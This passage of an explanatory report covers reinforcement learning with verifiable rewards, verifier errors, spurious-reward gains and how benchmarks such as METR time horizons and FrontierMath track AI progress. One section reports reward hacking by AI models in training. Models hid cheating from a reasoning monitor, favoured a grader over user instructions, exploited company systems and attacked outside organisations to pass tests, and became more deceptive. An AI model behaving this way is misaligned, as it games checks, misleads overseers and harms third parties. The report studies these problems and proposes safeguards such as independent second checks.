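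This explains why a checker that grades a fixed set of answers more accurately may be hardly any better as a reward. xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed set, but training with it as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points.

The outcome also depends partly on chance. In one experiment that used a model judge to supply the reward, five of ten otherwise identical runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train against.

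The evidence is narrow for a set of 58 studies. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and some of the central results come from a single run.

The reliance on Qwen could bias the evidence on reward hacking in either direction. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models were slow to learn exploits in coding problems, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models learned them much more readily. But in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, six models were first trained on examples of which 1.2% contained reward hacking, and the only two that went on to hack heavily were Qwen models.

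No study in the survey trained agents on long tasks and measured the effect of verifier errors. Most of the evidence about that kind of training comes from the companies that do it.

### What laboratories have reported

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects many of these reports. Rogero works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, so the selection isn't neutral. However, most of the reports come from the developers.

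In March 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from reasoning its models had written during training, in which they planned to pass tests without doing the work. A second model that read this reasoning could catch many such cases. But when OpenAI also used the second model's verdicts as part of the reward, the models could learn to exploit that verifier too, by continuing to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning.

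Alibaba's Qwen Team found something similar with coding agents in February 2026. After the team blocked one way of looking up existing solutions, the agents tried others. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined how OpenAI's o3 behaved when a user's instructions conflicted with what a grader would reward. As training went on, the model increasingly did what the grader would reward.

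The most serious case that Rogero describes took place at OpenAI in 2026. Models in training exploited one of OpenAI's internal software systems for more than two months, and the company noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Soon afterwards, its models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations over the internet, apparently to cheat on their tests.

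Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. This doesn't always happen. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on flawed coding tasks. Both models often cheated, even on tasks unlike those in training, but showed almost no bad behaviour where there was no reward to gain. The spread of cheating to new tasks is what matters most for judging a benchmark score, because a model that learned to cheat one faulty check can also cheat another.

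Companies now search training transcripts for these habits. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic used automated summaries to review several hundred thousand transcripts. The digest also describes a model that was being scored on speed and reran the same code until random variation gave it a better score, even though the code was no faster.

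Reward hacking doesn't seem to be going away as models improve. In a 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that it gets harder to reduce as models advance, and that the company had renewed its efforts to repair or remove training tasks that encourage bad behaviour. The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward can stay effective as the model trained on it gets stronger, so developers must keep improving the verifier too.

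### A second check that never becomes a reward

The GPT-4o grades in Huang and colleagues' experiment revealed the exploit because they had no influence on training. The model earned no reward for fooling GPT-4o, so those grades remained meaningful even after the checker's verdicts became unreliable. Lv and colleagues followed the same principle when they trained a model on open-ended questions. They evaluated it with GPT-4o and human graders rather than the reward model used in training, which it might have learned to exploit.

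Gupta and Joshi recommend that every study report a trusted second measure alongside the training reward. They also want studies to measure the verifier's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, because those answers change in between.

The second check needs to cover only a sample of answers, so it can be slow and expensive. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points, so an eight-point gap between the reward and the second check would be easy to detect.

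A gap can appear without reward hacking. In Zhang's experiment, the weak tests accepted wrong programs from the start, but at a rate that didn't grow, and the model still improved on new problems. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the gap opened suddenly while the second score fell. How the gap changes over time is therefore more informative than its size at any one moment.

A trusted check can also help during training, but then it is no longer independent. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect verifier for one step in ten, runs that would have stalled mostly recovered. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it for one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

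The second check must also have different weaknesses from the first. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained against judges that reason before deciding learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. Two language models may share a weakness, as the panel of nine judges did. A separately written test suite is a better second check for code, and people can grade a sample of responses for mathematics.

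Using the second check to choose a checkpoint also makes that check less reliable. If a team compares 50 checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest second score, it will tend to pick one that the check overrates, through luck or a flaw in the check. This effect is much smaller than that of thousands of training steps, but the published score should still come from questions and a checker that were not used to train the model or choose the checkpoint.

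## When a trained model scores higher, what has improved?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 78.5%. Even if the checker graded every answer correctly, the higher score doesn't show what the model gained. The model may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or become more consistent on problems it had solved only on some attempts. It may also have started putting its answers where the checker could extract them, or become better at recalling test questions it had already seen.

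Several of these can be true at once, but researchers can test for each:

| What improved | What to measure | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving ability | Many attempts at each new question, before and after training | The trained model solves questions that the original never does |
| Reliability | The same | The trained model succeeds more often on one attempt, but the original solves as many questions given enough attempts |
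| Answer formatting | Both models' saved responses, regraded by a checker that finds answers anywhere in the text | Most of the gain disappears |
| Recall of test questions | Questions newer than the model's training data | The gain is much smaller than on old questions |

### Two models that change places

Suppose a test has ten problems, and a model has a fixed chance of solving each on a single attempt. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning.

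| Problems | Base model's chance | Trained model's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, ranks the two models differently depending on k:

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 4 | 44% | 50% |
| 8 | 60% | 50% |
| 64 | 90% | 50% |

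Training made three problems easy for the model but left it unable to solve four others. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 64 attempts, so the base model eventually solves nine out of ten problems. The trained model either solves a problem in the first few attempts or never solves it, so extra attempts hardly help. The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants one good answer, although the base model can solve more of the problems with enough attempts.

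### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained by RLVR, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

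The training method helps explain this. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group sampled for it fails. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers has less than a 1% chance of including a correct one. Training on easier problems also makes the model's responses less varied, so it loses some of its rare solutions.

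A base model may just guess correctly if it has enough attempts. On AIME, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions that reached the right answer on problems a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. These samples are small, but lucky guesses don't seem to explain most of the base models' successes.

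Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained model's solutions were already among those the base model would write. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigns these solutions a high probability, but they tested this on only two problems. The pass@k results are stronger evidence. In contrast, they show that a model trained by distillation, which uses a stronger model's written-out solutions as training data, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

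Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to nine in ten, the user has something they didn't have before, but the base model could already produce the solution. A test with 256 attempts can't distinguish this case from one in which the base model could never have found the solution.

### Longer training, stricter scoring and a teacher

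One reply is that the models had not trained for long enough. *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, from NVIDIA, reports that NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) method showed that more training steps could expand the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result, so ProRL limits their conclusion more than it contradicts their data. But ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps, and the model stopped improving or even got worse. Long runs can also be unstable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one in which scores on competitive programming problems suddenly dropped, and the researchers had to reset parts of the training process to continue.

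Another reply is that pass@k gives base models credit for correct answers reached through bad reasoning. A stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and a language model approves the written reasoning (the chain of thought). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) used it to compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. Many of the base model's successes no longer counted, while the trained model's score stayed high.

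This depends on the judge detecting bad reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) found that it mostly doesn't. They changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions, so that the surrounding steps no longer supported it, and left the final answer correct. The judge from the original experiment accepted 90% of the intact solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two newer judges did no better. Deleting the last quarter of the working also made little difference.

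The judge may still have rejected some bad solutions from the base model, but its approval is poor evidence that the reasoning was sound. Human review has also supported pass@k more than the judge did. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that, in a manual check of sampled responses, valid reasoning supported most of the correct answers, especially at larger k.

The audit by Taşaltı and colleagues also found that giving models more tokens for each response raised pass@64 by more than fifty points. An apparent limit on a model's ability, as measured by pass@k, may therefore be caused by the token limit.

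In 2026, Cai and colleagues tested ordinary RLVR on five small models and found that it changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 points, which supports Yue and colleagues. They then tried a different approach, in three rounds:

1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, which identifies the problems it rarely or never solves.
2. It studies worked solutions from a teacher model to 20 problems near that limit.
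3. It trains by ordinary RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty.

Reinforcement learning with a small amount of outside help from a teacher raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. The help seems to let reinforcement learning reach problems it otherwise couldn't. But the new methods may have come from the teacher, as in distillation, so the result doesn't show that verdicts alone can produce them.

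All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading companies' models, because those companies don't release the base versions.

### Answers that moved into the box

RLVR on mathematics often raises scores on general knowledge tests too. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows that much of this gain can come from formatting rather than from reasoning that transfers. In one example, the base model and the trained model both choose B for a question about speed. The base model writes "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," while the trained model puts B in a box. A checker that reads only boxed answers marks only the trained model correct.

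With that checker, the gain on 500 science questions was 30.6 points. When Lyu graded the same responses with a checker that recognises an answer in either form, the gain fell to 9.8 points. Across three multiple-choice tests and four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. Formatting accounted for 82% of the original gain, or 77% when language models rather than Lyu's program read the responses.

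The 82% figure can't be applied to published gains in general, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some checkers to tests they were not written for. For a larger pair of models, trained with a different recipe, formatting explained almost none of the gain. Formatting also explained almost none of the gain on MATH-500 and GSM8K when the checker read only boxed answers, because the base and trained models both boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu's program could find.

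The way a question is presented can also make a base model look weak. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better on MATH-500 without the chat template, and that much of its apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level. In an essay that Lyu cites, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with official scores, and argued that low starting scores had inflated the reported gains. A fair comparison uses the best simple prompt for each model.

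### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

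Training with a verifier that tosses a coin produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though such a verifier has a J of zero, meaning its rewards are unrelated to whether an answer is correct.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from such rewards, and some got worse. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than any of the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

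### Three explanations for the coin-toss gains

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a useful behavior that training amplified. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions and predicts the output, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. During training with random rewards, the share with code eventually rose to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

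Random rewards could strengthen a habit because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The upper limit is typically 1.2 times the old probability. Once a token passes that limit, rewards stop pushing it up, but penalties still push it down. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random rewards and penalties then no longer cancel out, and the model produces more of what it already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the reliable gains disappeared, and some runs improved while others got worse by chance.

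Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gains mainly to contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a test released in May 2025, it reconstructed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. This is very strong evidence that the model had seen MATH-500.

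To test whether contamination explains the gains from random rewards, researchers generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained the same model on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, which eventually surpassed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

The experiment shows that correct rewards matter on clean problems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of contamination. Long sums with decimals are very different from competition problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Wu and colleagues also had to replace the usual 0-or-1 reward with partial credit for close answers, because the model almost never got every decimal right.

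Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model much directly. Clipping makes responses less varied, but they find that this alone doesn't improve scores. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which would mean that contamination in Qwen can't be the whole explanation. Experiments by Oertell and colleagues, which they cite, cast doubt on the effect itself, since random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

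An October 2026 experiment supports the idea that random rewards bring out abilities a model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes training an OLMo model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also contained instructions for solving a mathematics problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The strings contained no test questions, so the instructions must have drawn out useful behaviour.

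Habit and recall probably both contribute to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, and they may be hard to separate. Wu and colleagues found Python code in some of Qwen's answers to incomplete problems, so the model may have learned the problems and the habit from the same documents. The smaller gains on AIME 2025 suggest that recall matters, while the jump in score from a one-line prompt suggests that habit does too. In either case, rewards assigned by coin toss can't show a model which answers are right, so the gain must come mostly from something the model already had.

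### Controls for the next experiment

Testing a model on new questions is the most direct way to guard against recall. MathArena tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. LiveCodeBench records when each programming problem appeared, so evaluators can choose problems newer than the model. Yue and colleagues used 279 LiveCodeBench problems dated from August 2024 to January 2025.

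Taşaltı and colleagues note that copies of AIME problems appear in public datasets within days, so AIME 2025, which was a clean test for the models of early 2025, may not be one for a model trained in 2026. To get cleaner questions, the researchers used a Turkish olympiad held on 16 May 2026, after the release of every model in their study, and found its problems only in the organiser's file.

A lower score on a new test isn't enough to show that a model recalled answers to the old one, because the new questions may be harder. Comparing the model's gain over its starting model on both tests is a better check. In the retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR and its starting model both scored lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, but the gain from training was almost unchanged, at 8.0 points compared with 8.3. Both gains are uncertain because each test has only 30 questions.

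Researchers can also alter old questions. In the coin problem, changing eleven tosses to thirteen wouldn't help, because the answer would still be 1/2. With ten tosses the answer becomes 193/512, so a model that only remembers the original answer will get it wrong. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in common test problems, so it had learned more than a list of answers. But when they rewrote the same problem as a different story, it stopped using code.

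Robert and Qader recommend testing on old and new questions, repeating experiments outside the Qwen family, and including a random baseline. Their advice concerns a related training method, but it applies equally to RLVR. A result that appears in several model families is less likely to depend on what one company put in its training data.

The random baseline shows how much of a gain depends on the verdicts being right. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, a difference of 7.7 points. This difference can understate the effect of correct rewards, because two models can reach similar scores in different ways. Qwen used more and more code when trained with random rewards, whereas with correct rewards its use of code rose at first and then fell as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

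## Why do measures of AI progress rest on checkable tasks?

A controlled experiment can show what one round of training changed, but it is harder to measure how far the whole field came between 2023 and 2026, because researchers have to apply the same standard to models released years apart. The standard has to be cheap to apply, because there are hundreds of models, and it should give the same result whoever applies it. It also has to work on answers that few people could grade. Verifiers come closer to meeting these requirements than people or model judges do, but they don't fully meet any of them.

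A checker that accepted 0.5 for 1/2 in 2021 will accept it today, whereas Arena's voters seem to have become pickier. But the questions can change. Corrections to Humanity's Last Exam raised the same model's score, that of GPT-5.2, by about ten points. Even an unchanged question that was new to a model in 2023 may be in the training data of a model from 2026. Old models can also become unavailable, which is partly why METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, re-estimated results for only 14 of 33 earlier models when it enlarged its set of tasks in January.

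Checkable answers take far less time to grade than answers that need expert judgment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models. Expert grading on GDPval takes roughly 2,000 hours per model, so grading 179 models that way would take one person about 180 years of full-time work. Tests with checkable answers can still take a lot of work to create, because someone has to write the tasks and find out how hard they are for people. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

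Outsiders who have the answer key or the tests can confirm a company's score by rerunning the check. But they often use different tools, time limits or internet access than the company did, and any of these can change the score. Keeping the questions private protects them from contamination but stops most outsiders from repeating the test.

An answer key also lets a program grade answers to questions that almost no one can solve. But someone has to find the correct answers first, and fewer people can do that as the questions get harder.

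### Verifier's law

The properties that make a task easy to score also make it easy to train on. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei gives five conditions for a task to be easy to verify:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
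3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

The coin question meets the first four. It fails the fifth because an answer can only be right or wrong, but averaging the results over many questions gives a graded score. By contrast, it would take years to find out whether a diet of only bison and broccoli is good for people, though anyone can propose one in seconds.

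Preparation can make a task easier to verify. Reading code to find mistakes is slow, but running it against a good test suite is quick once someone has written the suite. So when a benchmark's designers write an answer key or a set of tests, they also prepare the task for reinforcement learning, whether or not they mean to.

Wei predicts that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions, and that it will be much better at verifiable tasks than at others. As evidence, he notes that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular without meeting the first four conditions. There are therefore few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with, so this record is only weak evidence for the law. Wei's explanation of why the law should hold is more persuasive.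 Fast and accurate checks let a model learn from far more attempts and learn more from each one.

### Is checking easier than doing?

John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking is not always easier than doing. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, since one that prints "hello" will do, but no procedure can correctly determine whether every program stops. Wentworth thinks the usual intuition that checking is easier comes from a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. Checking is often easier than solving within that class, but this doesn't show that the same is true of problems outside it.

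Several replies point out that the person who sets a task can refuse work that is hard to check. Someone who asked for a program that stops, and received one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, could send it back or ask for a proof along with the program. Another commenter gave the example of a product of two primes. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but finding the factors of 8,051 takes longer. If the person who made the number also supplies the factors, checking is easy again. Lean works on the same principle, because the model has to supply every step that the kernel needs.

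A defender of the argument answered that the real difficulty comes from adversaries. Verifying that software is secure means ruling out every possible attack, and an opponent will look for one the verifier missed. Reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The main critic replied that people can usually confirm a flaw once someone points it out, so AI systems could help by finding flaws. But according to a further comment, fixing every flaw an AI reports doesn't establish that none are left.

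The critics are right that evaluation designers can choose tasks with easy checks, so Wentworth's argument casts no doubt on a verdict about the coin question. It applies with more force to test suites, because a few inputs must represent all possible inputs. It also applies to training against a verifier, which can exploit the verifier's errors by reinforcing whatever it wrongly accepts. Tasks chosen because they are easy to check are also not a fair sample of the work people want done.

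### Putting benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark rarely covers more than a few years. Early models fail nearly every question, later ones pass nearly every question, and only those in between get informative scores. The method that Ho and colleagues developed joins many benchmarks together. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and predicts the score as

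score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The software searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to all the published scores.

The capabilities in this table are the paper's own estimates. The three benchmarks are invented, each with a slope of 3.

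| Model | Capability | Easy test (D = 0.5) | Medium test (D = 2.2) | Hard test (D = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 98% | 22% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 99% | 51% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99.8% | 79% | 1.7% |

Only the medium test separates the three models clearly. Suppose a new model takes only that test and scores 90%. Solving the equation for C gives 2.2 + ln(9)/3, or about 2.93, and the formula predicts a score of 4% on the hard test. Models that have taken several tests link those tests, so the estimates for two models can be compared even if the two have no test in common.

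The formula also shows why scores near the maximum are hard to interpret. In the data, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, on a test with a slope of 3, going from 50% to 51% takes about nine days, while going from 98% to 99% takes about five months. One error in the answer key could therefore look like months of progress or delay when scores are near the maximum.

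These units have no natural zero, so the researchers set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, uses the same method but with numbers that are easier to read. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and draws on benchmarks in coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. If the lower anchor is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the researchers' units equals about 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

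One number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The data also combine Epoch's own tests with outside tests, which often used different tools for different models.

### Time horizons

METR's measure has a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR estimates it in four steps:

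1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. The model attempts each task six times. Most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
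4. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long GPT-5 worked on them. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

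METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports the original finding that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had since reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. News reports called this a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

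The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Most human times in the new set are also estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the published results with several kinds of error in the human times. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people moved every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting the people who failed, whom METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

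The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. This could happen if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

A test with too few hard tasks has the same problem as a benchmark on which models score near 100%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the January prediction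 but comes from a different set of tasks.

### FrontierMath, from 5% to 97.6%

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to stay difficult. Glazer and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, asked mathematicians for problems that can take an expert hours or days but end in a definite answer, such as a large whole number or an exact formula. The answers must be hard to guess without doing most of the work. A program compares the model's answer with the key, which makes advanced mathematics easy to score, but this design leaves out proofs.

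Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark and originally had 48 problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, and eight across two runs. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version of the tier in September 2026 and solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. Corrections in the revised version may explain some of the rise from 38%, but could hardly explain all of it.

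OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions, which raises a worry about contamination. Epoch kept the other 20 private as a check. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. The gap wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that access inflated the score.

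Few people expected Tier 4 to last only 14 months. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still far beyond the best models, but warned that their method probably exaggerated the difficulty. When nearly every model scores close to zero, it is hard to tell from the data where scores will start to rise. At the same time, models reached or nearly reached the maximum score on other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

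### Problems with no answer key

When models saturate a test, designers usually replace it with a harder one of the same kind, as when FrontierMath followed MATH. Each replacement costs more than the last, because designers need rarer experts to write the questions and confirm the answers.

Unsolved problems can be used without an answer key if a program can check proposed solutions. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. Nobody has to know the best arrangement to score one. A program confirms that the eleven hexagons don't overlap and all fit inside the larger one, then measures its side. Google's AlphaEvolve system searches for solutions to such problems by generating candidates, scoring them and building on the best. For open problems that call for a proof, a formal statement defines what must be proved, just as the rules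 about hexagons define a valid arrangement. Lean could check the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture although no earlier proof existed to compare it with.

Solving an open problem is some of the strongest evidence of what a model can do, because the model can't have memorised a solution that didn't exist, and the solution is valuable in itself. But open problems are poorly suited to tracking progress over time. Each can be solved for the first time only once, and afterwards the solution may enter the training data of later models. A failure is weak evidence of what a model can't do, because nobody knows in advance how hard a problem is or whether the hoped-for solution exists. Companies may also announce the problems their models solved without listing all the ones they tried, in which case readers can't calculate a success rate.

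### What the trend lines leave out

Suppose half of all useful work is checkable, and models initially succeed at 20% of each half. After two years of training against verifiers, they succeed at 80% of the checkable work and 30% of the rest. Overall success has risen by 35 points, but a benchmark made of checkable tasks shows a rise of 60. It would show the same rise if models had improved just as much at everything else.

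Measuring progress on checkable tasks creates a selection problem because developers train models on the same kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

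Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress and found clear acceleration in three: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models had. Epoch warns that all three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and that progress may not have sped up as much in other work.

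The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. A program scores WeirdML too, so checkability evidently doesn't guarantee rapid gains. Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, but it suggests that developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. If that explanation is right, a trend based on tasks that developers concentrated on can overstate progress even on other checkable tasks.

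Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is good evidence that the two methods track the same thing, but both rely mainly on tasks that a program can score, so they could agree closely and still miss slower progress on other kinds of task. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, though the horizons were very different. That study also relied largely on benchmarks, so it broadened the subjects more than the ways of judging success.

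This doesn't prove that progress elsewhere has been slower, since skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over. Finding out requires tasks that a program can't score. METR included some in its November update, and models were improving on those as well, but Faisal reports that there are too few to predict how fast the improvement will continue.

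## How well do checked scores predict performance on open-ended work?

One way to find out is to show work that has passed an automatic check to the people who would have to use it. In a study published in March 2026, METR did this with code written for SWE-bench Verified.

### Would the project accept the code?

METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into an open-source project. Two were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from pytest. These three projects are among the benchmark's twelve and account for 95 of its 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written patches from the same benchmark that the projects had merged.

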